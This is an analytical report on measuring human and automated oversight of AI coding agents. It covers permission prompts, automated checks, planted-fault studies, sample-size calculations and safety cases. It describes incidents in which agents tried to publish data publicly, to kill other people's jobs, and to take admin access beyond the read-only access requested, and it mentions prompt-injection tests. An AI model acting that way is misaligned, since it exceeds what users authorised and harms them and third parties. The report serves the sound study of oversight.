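Usage records cover far more people than interviews do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code differed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

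Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the same figures could arise even if users paid no closer attention. Users who have turned off permission prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. An agent that does not pause for approval may also do more work in each turn, which gives users more to interrupt.

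The reasons for interrupting are mixed too. According to a model that classified 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements, none of which involves catching a mistake.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The analysis included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Many less enthusiastic users presumably never got that far, so the figures do not show how individual users changed.

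Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Experiments with simple tasks may therefore study oversight where it is most common. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, a category that includes sending an ordinary email to a customer. Irreversible mistakes must be even less common, and far rarer than the faults in most experiments. A model classified the actions, and Anthropic cannot see checks its customers make elsewhere.

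None of these records contains a catch rate. Outsiders also have little chance to look for one because, as Anthropic acknowledges, AI companies often choose the questions that their published analyses address. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run studies on its usage data.

### Comparing harm in real sessions

Anthropic has published one comparison of harm in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

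Anthropic found harm of at least severity level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The gap appeared at every severity level it tested. The check may prevent more harm than people do, but the gap could also come from how users chose a mode or how sessions were flagged or graded.

Manual approval was the default at the time, so users of the check had chosen it or worked for a company that had. They may have been more experienced or used it for safer work. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Suppose that 21% of flagged sessions involving live systems contained serious harm, whichever safeguard was in use, and that no other sessions did. If 30% of the manual sessions and 11.4% of the sessions using the check involved live systems, the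 rates of serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two safeguards worked equally well.

Flagging could create the gap because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 sessions with the automated check might each include 63 with serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 of the manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 of the sessions with the automated check, again including all 63, the rate is 2.4%. The extra flags might be false alarms, or attempts that the check had blocked. Flagging could also have the opposite effect and hide part of a real advantage.

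The grading could also introduce error, because it depended on a model's judgment of what the user had requested. People who expect no further prompts may write fuller instructions at the start. A deletion mentioned there would count as requested, but the same deletion might not count if the user only approved it at a prompt. The grading model and the check may also miss the same kinds of damage. Leaving that damage out of both percentages would make the relative difference look larger than it was.

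Even a perfect comparison of manual mode with the automated check would not isolate the effect of the attention people pay to prompts. By June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had rules that let the agent run almost any code through a program such as Python without asking. In manual mode, a harmful command could run under such a rule without anyone seeing a prompt, whereas the automated check does not apply these broad rules.

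Anthropic does not report how many sessions it compared. If each group had 1,000 sessions, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. If each had 100, the difference would be about six sessions versus two, which chance could easily explain.

The check also did better in the 1,053-tester experiment, which avoids the first two problems because the testers and the check judged the same commands. A real advantage for the check is therefore more likely, but its size in ordinary work remains unknown. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the check the default on some plans, which may allow a better comparison. Researchers could compare harm across all sessions before and after that date, on plans that switched and plans that did not. Users could still change the setting, but the timing of the switch would not depend on the kind of work they were doing.

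### Planting faults in live work

Reviewers sometimes stop serious harm outside experiments. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a person refusing a malicious change that an agent had proposed to public software. An organisation can estimate how often its own reviewers would stop serious harm by planting faults in the work they normally review.

Airports already test screeners during real work, using a method called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. This makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and identifies those who miss too many. In the United States, screeners who find too few of the images in a month may have to retrain, according to the Government Accountability Office's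 *Aviation Security* (2016).

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Fifty-one screeners then rated 600 of the images and judged 34% unrealistic, because the object sat in an impossible position or at an odd angle, or because no attacker would hide it so badly. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

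Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% detection rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider the rates useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more projected threats also do better in certification tests. Covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real object through the checkpoint, can also be misleading. GAO (2016) reported that, based on an independent contractor's tests, the US screening agency's own covert tests had probably overstated its officers' performance.

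Projected threats also allow researchers to run experiments during real work. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, studied 41 screeners at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20. In the longer sessions, the share of projected threats that screeners caught stayed stable under low or average workload but fell over time under high workload. Screeners could stop early if they felt tired, so the data from the final minutes came mostly from people who still felt alert, and the true decline may be larger.

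*Why stop after 20 minutes?*, an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, found no decline over 60 minutes. An airport that relied only on this simulation might have lengthened sessions without making an exception for busy periods.

It is less clear whether planted threats help people find real ones, which are too rare at airports for a direct test. The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with known targets and feedback to a block of 250. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mainly on the kind that appeared more often in the added trials. If the same is true of people overseeing agents, planting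 destructive commands would do little to help engineers notice that an agent is about to cancel the wrong person's job.

### Adapting the method to agents

A company could test an engineer by changing the text of a permission prompt, as Anthropic did with its testers. It would then reveal the test and show the real prompt, because the engineer has not yet judged the real command. Airports rescreen the bag for the same reason, as they did throughout Buser and colleagues' study. Planting a defect in finished code is riskier because someone may build on the code or release it, so the company would need software that blocks the release until the defect is gone.

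Engineers can consent to tests without knowing when each one will come. Buser and colleagues explained their study to the screeners in advance and got their informed consent. The aviation authority also required the researchers to monitor detection throughout and to stop the study immediately if the airport's security was at risk. A software company should tell its engineers whether the results can affect their jobs. If so, engineers may start rejecting anything doubtful, which would raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

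Measuring catch rates more precisely takes more tests, which cause more disruption. An engineer who answers 100 prompts a day, one in every 1,000 of them a test, will face about 25 tests in a working year. If she catches 15, her catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 77%. This is too wide to compare her with a colleague, but 40 such engineers would provide 1,000 tests and a much more precise estimate for the team. In Buser and colleagues' study, about 2% of images contained a projected threat. At that rate she would see two tests a day. They would take perhaps a minute, although she might lose more time to broken concentration.

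Reviewers will also learn to recognise the tests. A command to wipe a disk stands out if the agent has spent the past hour correcting a web page. Companies can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on mistakes their own agents have made, fitting them to the task in progress and replacing them often. After each test, they can ask whether the reviewer realised it was a test, and calculate the catch rate separately for tests that nobody recognised.

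Frequent tests also make faults more common, which may make overseers more alert. In a permanent programme, unlike a one-off study, any extra alertness is part of how the oversight system works, so the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue.

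## How to design a rigorous study of reviewer and agent together

A company can plant faults in live work only after its engineers start using the agent, so it needs an experiment to find out beforehand how well they will supervise it. For example, a software company might be deciding whether its engineers should approve every action a coding agent takes, or whether an automated check should clear the routine actions and leave only the doubtful ones to the engineers.

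### Stating the claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. It includes a template that forces researchers to name the population, the task, the assigned condition, the comparison and the period. Filled in for this company, the claim might read:

*Over two three-hour sessions, professional engineers who maintain a web service with version 3 of the agent stop a larger share of its dangerous actions if an automated check clears the routine ones than if they approve every action.*

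The claim covers engineers with at least two years' professional experience who already use coding agents, so students and general testers cannot take part. The engineers use their normal editor and tests, and spend the first half-hour learning the project and planning the work with the agent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that incentives can dramatically affect how participants perform. Every engineer therefore earns the same fee, plus a bonus if the project's owner judges the finished work fit for release.

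Nobody knows whether the claim is true, although Yan's short experiment found no such benefit. The company has to decide how large an improvement would justify changing its practice. Anthropic's testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands. The researchers could assume the same rate for engineers who are asked to approve every action, and design the study to detect a doubling to 28%.

### Five arms and what they identify

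The study has five arms, or groups that work under different conditions:

- **Agent alone:** the agent does the tasks and nothing stops it.
- **Person alone:** an engineer does the same tasks without AI.
- **Agent with reviewer:** an engineer answers a permission prompt for every action.
- **Agent with check:** an automated check blocks any action it considers dangerous.
- **Agent with both:** the check clears the actions it considers safe, and an engineer decides on the rest.

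In the two arms with a reviewer, the engineer also reads the finished code before its release. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Agent with reviewer and agent alone | How much harm the engineer prevents, and how much good work the engineer blocks |
| Agent with check and agent alone | The same for the check |
| Agent with both and agent with reviewer | Whether clearing routine prompts helps the engineer stop dangerous actions (the main claim) |
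| Agent with both and agent with check | What changes when an engineer can overrule the check and reads the finished code |
| Agent with both and person alone | Whether the company is better off using the agent at all |

In the comparison behind the main claim, the engineer sees fewer prompts, and a larger share of them contain a fault. The comparison can show that the arrangement works, but not which change was responsible.

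An engineer who can overrule the check may release an action that it would have blocked, whether harmless or dangerous, but cannot stop a dangerous action that the check has already cleared. The arm with a reviewer and no check shows whether engineers would catch such actions, because engineers in that arm review every action. If a company wanted the engineer to judge every action, including those the check had cleared, it would need a sixth arm, because that is a different oversight system.

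Two of the arms, the agent with the check and the agent without it, need no participants, so researchers can run them thousands of times to estimate how often the agent attempts something dangerous and how often the check blocks harmless work. These runs should contain no planted faults, because the estimates would then depend on how many faults the researchers chose to plant. The arm in which engineers work alone has no agent to plant faults in, so researchers can compare it with the other arms on the share of tasks completed correctly and without serious damage, and on the time the tasks took.

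The arm without AI is also the hardest to run. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat its experiment on how much AI speeds up open-source developers. According to a passage quoted in *Cyborg evals*, 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals included no effect, but METR thinks AI could save much more time on the tasks that developers held back. The company's researchers can reduce this problem by assigning the tasks themselves, accepting only engineers who agree in advance to work in any arm, and reporting how many drop out of each.

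Engineers who are supposed to work alone may also use AI secretly. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. One expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. The experts suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty afterwards so they could admit to using AI without losing their pay.

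### Adding time limits and expertise

Each engineer can work one session with a ten-second countdown on every permission prompt and one session without it, in random order. Differences in skill between engineers then cannot explain a difference between the sessions. This comparison applies only to the two arms with a reviewer, since the others have no prompts.

Researchers cannot assign expertise at random, but they can measure it before the study with a short test of finding faults in code. They can then split the engineers into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups and randomise within each group, so that every arm gets the same mix. Comparisons between the two groups remain observational, because skilled engineers may also be more cautious or less hurried.

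The test should measure skill at the work rather than familiarity with agents. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but an imbalance in skill this large between arms could easily hide the effect of the check or be mistaken for it.

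### Choosing and validating the faults

Each engineer's two sessions contain 300 actions:

| Kind of action | Number | Who sees it in the arm with both |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and the check flags it | 6 | The engineer |
| Dangerous, but the check clears it | 1 | Nobody |
| Harmless, but the check flags it | 24 | The engineer |
| Harmless and routine | 269 | Nobody |

An engineer who must review every action answers 300 prompts, of which about 2% are dangerous. An engineer with the check answers 30, of which 20% are dangerous. Engineers in both arms see the same six dangerous actions, which are used for the main comparison, and the same 24 harmless ones. The harmless actions provide a false-alarm rate, so researchers can calculate *d′* and distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion. Each harmless action should resemble a dangerous one. If a dangerous action deletes a live database,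 its harmless counterpart might delete a temporary copy that the task no longer needs.

Real incidents are the best source of faults. Anthropic describes three from its own work, which would give the study three classes:

- **Disclosure:** after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- **Destruction:** in a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs.
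- **Excessive access:** asked to set up read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

However, Anthropic's check stopped all three, so researchers also need incidents that a check missed and faults written by engineers who do not know how the check works.

The finished code also needs planted faults. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 10 about security vulnerabilities. Planting one subtle bug and one vulnerability in the code each engineer reviews would cover both concerns. The researchers would analyse these two faults separately from the dangerous actions.

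The researchers might prepare 24 dangerous actions that the check flags, eight from each class, and give each engineer two at random from each class. A larger collection matters because faults vary in difficulty. Across the tasks used by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that participants resolved ranged from 8% to 75%. If the catch rates of individual faults have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average catch rate for six faults could easily be 10 points away from the average for all such faults, however many people take part. With 24 faults, the typical error falls to 5 points.

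Each fault then has to pass several tests. Researchers run it in an isolated copy of the project to confirm that it does the damage they expect. Ten engineers outside the study judge it alongside harmless actions, with no time limit, and the researchers keep it only if at least nine consider it dangerous. Shi and colleagues similarly accepted only datasets whose answers were at least 90% accurate. The engineers also say whether the prompt, the trace and the project files contain enough information to recognise the danger. If not, a miss reflects a flaw in the interface rather than a lapse by the reviewer. Finally, the engineers see planted faults mixed with the agent's genuine mistakes. If they can tell which are planted, the researchers rewrite the planted faults.

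A pilot comes next. Dissanayake and colleagues tried their experiment on six people, changed the interface and tasks in response, and left those six out of the analysis. If nobody in the pilot catches a fault, that fault cannot help researchers distinguish between the arms, but removing it would inflate the catch rate, so researchers should keep it if it is dangerous.

Software inserts each planted action at a random point where it fits the task, in place of one of the agent's own. The random timing lets researchers test whether engineers catch fewer planted actions as the session goes on. If the engineer approves the action, the software simulates a normal result and the work continues, because visible damage would tell the engineer what to look for.

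### Hiding the purpose without mistreating participants

Engineers will know which arm they are in, because they can see how many prompts appear. Paskov and colleagues report that, in such studies, researchers can rarely hide the AI from participants, whose expectations may therefore affect the results. The company's researchers can still hide what they are measuring. The consent form says that the study concerns how engineers work with coding agents, that the software records what they do, and that the researchers will explain some details only at the end.

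Before explaining the study, the researchers ask each engineer what they thought it was about and whether any action seemed planted. They should report the results both with and without the people who guessed it was a test. Excluding them would bias the catch rate downwards, because noticing a dangerous action makes people suspect a test.

The people who score the finished work should not know which arm of the study it came from. Two of them should score each piece independently, using rules fixed in advance, and the researchers should report how often they agree. Even careful people can interpret the same behaviour differently. In *Looks Fine to Me*, two researchers classified a sample of participants' messages and test code and agreed on 75% of it.

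*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* allows deception only if an ethics board approves it and the researchers debrief participants. In the debriefing, the researchers show the engineer each planted fault, explain why they hid it, say that missing some is common, and offer to delete the engineer's data. The company must never receive individual results. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge as limitations that they obtained no ethics review and that their materials contained no explicit consent procedure, withdrawal information or privacy notice.

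If researchers debrief participants immediately, the first engineers may warn their colleagues. To reduce this risk, researchers can recruit from many companies, or ask the ethics board for permission to debrief everyone after the last session.

### How many engineers the study needs

With one planted fault per person, the number of people needed in each arm is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

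where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that if the arms did not differ, the study would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 14% to 28%, *n* is about 132.

Giving each engineer several faults reduces the number of people, but not in proportion, because a careful engineer tends to catch most faults and a careless one tends to miss them. If *m* is the number of faults per person and *ρ* the correlation between one person's results, the study needs more observations by a factor of

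1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

With six faults and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2. Each arm therefore needs 264 observations instead of 132, which 44 engineers can provide.

| Design | Engineers per arm |
|---|---|
| One fault each | 132 |
| Six faults each | 44 |
| Twelve faults each | 36 |
| Six faults each, with a stricter 0.5% level | 75 |
| Six faults each, to test whether the check's effect is 14 points larger for skilled engineers | 176 |

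Doubling the faults from six to twelve reduces the required sample by only eight engineers per arm, which doesn't justify making faults twice as common. Comparing the check's effect on skilled and less skilled engineers takes four times as many people as estimating its overall effect, because researchers have to estimate the effect separately in each half of the sample and then subtract one estimate from the other. Most companies should treat this comparison as exploratory.

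*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the 0.5% level for new claims because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse the same data. Paying three arms of 44 engineers $100 an hour for six hours each would cost about $79,000, and three arms of 75 would cost $135,000. The extra $56,000 is worth spending if the company will cite the result as evidence of safety. For comparison, the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants.

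*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task. It favours detailed description of how AI changes people's behaviour, partly because the results do not currently inform a single go or no-go decision. But this company does face such a decision, and description cannot establish how many faults get through. Screen recordings and interviews are still worth collecting because they can show why engineers missed a fault.

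A small study can show that reviewers are unreliable, but it can hardly ever show that they are very reliable. If engineers catch 12 faults out of 12, their true miss rate could still be 22%, because reviewers who miss 22% of faults would catch 12 in a row about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a study needs 299 catches without a miss, since 299 is the smallest *k* for which 0.99 to the power of *k* is at most 0.05. If the engineers miss one fault, the study needs 473 faults in total. These numbers assume independent results, and results from the same engineer may not be independent, so 50 engineers who each catch six faults have not quite shown a miss rate below 1%, even though they have made 300 catches.

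### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the first engineer starts, the researchers register the main outcome, the smallest improvement that matters, the number of participants, the rules for excluding data and the method of analysis. A public plan would reveal the study's purpose to participants, so the researchers need a registry that records the date but keeps the plan private until data collection ends. They explain any later changes in the final report. They can run other analyses if they label them exploratory.

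The main analysis can use a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds of a catch = baseline + arm + time limit + session + engineer + fault.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a catch divided by the chance of a miss. The engineer term accounts for some people being more careful than others, and the fault term accounts for some faults being harder to catch. Leaving out these terms would make the result look too certain. Suppose engineers catch 14% of 264 faults in one arm and 28% of 264 in the other. If the researchers treat the observations as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 7 to 21 percentage points. If they account for the correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the interval is about 4 to 24 points.

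Engineers stay in the arm they were assigned to, even if they break the rules, since dropping rule-breakers could leave more diligent people in one arm than in another. Researchers should also compare how much data each arm loses. Shi and colleagues' answer-reading software at first discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working alone on one dataset, but only 0.08% from people with one form of assistance, because it rejected formats such as "1. TRUE". This error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of that assistance until the team found it and recovered 1,376 answers.

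The report should give results separately for each class of fault, because an average catch rate of 28% could mean that engineers caught most destructive commands and almost no disclosures. With two faults per class for each of 44 engineers, a catch rate of 28% for one class would have a confidence interval of about 18% to 38%, which is wide but still informative. The report should also give the false-alarm rate, the time per decision and the number of tasks completed, and state which differences the study was too small to detect. Each of the 44 engineers in the arm without the check would see one dangerous action that the check had cleared. That would be enough to show only whether engineers caught most of these actions or hardly any.

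Medical research has checklists for these details. CONSORT-AI covers reports of clinical trials of AI, and SPIRIT-AI covers their protocols. Both include information that ordinary trial reports lack, such as the AI system's version and how people interacted with it. They are designed for clinical settings and fairly stable products, so researchers studying agents also have to record the system prompt, the permission settings and the exact wording of the prompts that engineers saw.

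The company that sells the agent or the check should not run the study alone. An outside team can write the faults, assign the engineers, hold the data and publish the result, while the company supplies a fixed version of the product. The faults must stay secret from the company's developers, who could otherwise tune the check to catch them. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check, it kept back a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The outside team also needs a contract that lets it publish an unwelcome result. For commercial or security reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed.

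Even a good first study should be replicated. Replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals, according to research cited in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. A second team could use the same protocol with new engineers and new faults.

### When the model changes before the study ends

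The company may be using a newer model by the time the researchers have their result. A provider can also change a model during the study without announcing it. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model started refusing more requests while the team was planning an experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

The company can prevent changes to the agent during the study if the provider agrees to keep one version available. Otherwise, the researchers should run all the arms at the same time, so that an update affects them equally. The study would then measure supervision of a changing agent, but the comparison between the arms would remain fair.

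Changes after the study are harder to deal with, but the researchers do not have to start again. They can reuse the tasks, the harmless controls and most of the planted faults, because software inserts them whichever model is running. The two arms without participants need only computing time, so the company can run them on the day a new model appears and learn whether the agent attempts a greater number of dangerous actions or new kinds of them.

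To have reviewers ready to take part, the company could also maintain a panel of perhaps 200 engineers who have already passed the skills test and given general consent, and invite each at most twice a year. Panel members will know from their first debriefing that some actions are planted, so each study should include some newcomers. If panel members catch many more faults than newcomers, the panel's results overstate ordinary performance.

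With a panel in place, the company can run a small bridging study to find out whether the old result still holds with the new agent. *Cyborg evals* proposes a similar comparison between people assisted by the current generation of AI and people assisted by the next. Suppose engineers caught 28% of dangerous actions with the old agent, and the company wants to rule out a fall to 14% with the new one. If each engineer works with only one version and encounters six faults, the study needs 43 engineers per version for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. If each engineer instead works with both versions in random order and encounters three faults with each, about 34 engineers are enough in total, because differences between engineers largely cancel out.

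A series of bridging studies can miss a gradual decline. If each of four updates lowers the catch rate by five points, the rate will fall from 28% to 8%, but no single study of this size is likely to detect a five-point drop. The company should compare each new version with the original as well as the previous version, as long as the provider keeps the original available.

The company should also decide in advance which changes require which tests. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is US guidance for makers of medical devices that use AI, offers a precedent. Such a plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and what their impact will be (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). For a coding agent, the plan might require the automated runs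 after every update and a bridging study after any new model or change to the wording of prompts. If the company redesigned the interface or gave the agent a new kind of power, such as access to live customer data, it would have to repeat the full experiment.

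## How the results should enter deployment decisions

Anthropic relied partly on an experiment with human reviewers when it made its automated check the default in Claude Code in August 2026. The change first applied to new sessions on individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start with the check on for every plan, both in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

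### The evidence behind Anthropic's new default

Anthropic asked whether the check was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a low bar, but a reasonable one for a default, which mostly affects people who click through. It would be the wrong bar for a bank whose engineers study every change to its payment system. The company cited two comparisons with people and two outside tests of the check:

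| Evidence | Result for the check | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with 1,053 testers | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands | Blocked 13.6% |
| Flagged sessions from real use | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% | 6.3% with manual approval |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, inserted into real coding sessions | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements | Not tested |
| Trajectory Labs' attempts to hijack the agent through content it read | No successes in 720 attempts | Not tested |

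Anthropic wrote that the check matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, but only the first two rows compare it with people. The last row is also weak evidence about the check, because Anthropic's latest models already resisted nearly all attacks of that kind without it, with only 0.09% succeeding. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, responded to this result by asking for more independent confirmation. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had already tested an earlier version of the check and found that it missed dangerous actions far more often when tasks were deliberately ambiguous about how far the agent could go.

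Anthropic designed Claude Code to go back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate of an earlier version, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 mistaken blocks, so reaching that limit usually means that the agent is doing something wrong or that the check has misinterpreted the task. The user, who may have been away for an hour, then has to work out what the agent has been doing just when its next action is unusually likely to be dangerous. This is the problem Bainbridge described, and the experiment with testers did not cover it.

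The check is also designed to always block certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. Users who want such an action have to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

The evidence supports roughly this decision, since it favours the check over habitual clicking but not over careful review. Productivity was also a consideration. Anthropic reports that business-plan customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes, although they chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway.

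OpenAI had released a similar check for its coding agent, Codex, in April. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the check caught 90.3% of synthetic actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions. They don't report how many of the same actions people caught, so the results can't show whether replacing human reviewers with the check made users safer.

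### Why the miss rates of two layers cannot be multiplied

A company that uses both a check and a reviewer can underestimate their combined miss rate if it multiplies their individual miss rates. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%, which multiplies to 9.5%. The actual share that got past both was 10.4%, because the testers caught only six (5.2%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed.

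Multiplying works only if the reviewer is as likely to catch a fault that the check missed as any other fault. The correct calculation is

share missed by both = share missed by the check × share of those that the reviewer also misses.

With the testers' figures, this is 11.0% × 94.8%, or 10.4%. The mistake made little difference here because the testers caught so few commands of any kind, but it matters more when reviewers catch more. Suppose a company's engineers catch 60% of all dangerous commands. Multiplying the two overall miss rates, 11.0% × 40%, would give 4.4% getting past both layers. But if the engineers' catch rate falls by the same proportion as the testers' did on the commands that the check misses, they catch only about 23% of those, and 8.5% get past both.

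Researchers can't tell from separate tests of the two layers how many faults would get past both. A check that misses 11% of faults and a reviewer who misses 40% could together miss anywhere from none to 11%. To measure the combined miss rate, researchers have to give both layers the same faults and report how many each caught that the other missed, how many both caught and how many neither caught.

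Two layers share fewer blind spots if they rely on different information. Anthropic shows its check the user's messages and the agent's commands, but hides the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. A persuasive explanation might therefore mislead a reviewer without affecting the check. But if nothing available to either shows that a "temporary" folder holds the only copy of a customer's files, both may let the agent delete it. Reviewers may also be less careful because they know the check is there. The testers judged the commands without the check, so their results do not include this effect.

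Who makes the final decision matters even more. Letting either the check or the tester block a command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, but requiring both to object would have stopped only 13.0%. A company that lets reviewers overrule the check's blocks is requiring both to object. Reviewers would probably examine flagged commands more carefully than the testers examined unmarked ones, but a company that relies on this should measure it.

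Anthropic's check is a small example of the same problem. In its earlier version, a fast filter missed 6.6% of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised and wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions and could release them. Adding this stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The trade-off may well have been worthwhile, since few people would use an agent that stopped at one harmless action in 12.

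### From catch rates to expected harm

A miss rate does not show how much damage to expect. That also depends on how often the agent attempts each kind of fault and how much a typical one costs:

expected damage = faults attempted × share that gets through × average damage per fault.

The company should calculate this separately for each class of fault and add up the results. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, of which 1,000 are faulty:

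| | Deletes recoverable files | Damages live data |
|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 900 | 100 |
| Share the check misses | 8% | 38% |
| Faults that get through | 72 | 38 |
| Average damage | $200 | $50,000 |
| Expected damage | $14,400 | $1,900,000 |

Like the check in Anthropic's experiment, this one misses 11% of faults overall. If the company applied that average to both classes, it would expect about $570,000 of damage, less than a third of the correct figure.

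Suppose the company adds a reviewer who can block actions but not release them, and who catches only 5% of the faults that the check misses. Reviewing all million actions for 30 seconds each would take about 8,300 hours, which at $100 an hour would cost $830,000 and prevent about $96,000 of damage. But if only 20,000 of the actions touch live data, reviewing just those would cost about $17,000 and prevent $95,000 of damage. Even if the reviewer also stopped one harmless action in 20 and wasted five minutes each time, the total cost would be about $25,000.

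The same poor catch rate can therefore justify removing prompts for routine work and keeping them for dangerous work. Reviewers who see a fiftieth as many prompts may also catch a larger share of the faults, but the arrangement is worthwhile even if they don't.

The number of attempted faults has to come from automated runs of the agent and from incident records.

Expected damage is a poor guide when a single fault could destroy the company. If overseers miss 0.05 such faults in an average year, the chance of missing at least one within ten years is about 40%. Most owners would want to limit that chance directly instead of weighing it against engineers' time. One way is to prevent the agent from taking any action that could cause such a fault.

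### A claim that a safety case can use

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in the nuclear, aviation and autonomous vehicle industries already write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to decide whether to deploy a system, and that regulators use them to check whether developers meet safety requirements. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

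"An engineer reviews every flagged action" is not a useful premise for such an argument, because it gives no idea of how many dangerous actions the engineer stops. A study like the one designed in the previous section can supply a better premise. If the 44 engineers who worked with the automated check stopped 28% of the dangerous actions it passed to them, the company could claim:

*Professional engineers who maintain a web service with version 3 of the agent, and who answer about five prompts an hour, stop at least 20% of the destructive, disclosing or over-privileged actions that the check passes to them.*

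The 20% is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around 28%. Using 28% would be careless, because the true rate is about as likely to be below it as above it. The claim covers three classes of fault because the study tested those three. It leaves out subtle bugs in the finished code, which need their own figure, and actions that the check clears, which the engineers never see.

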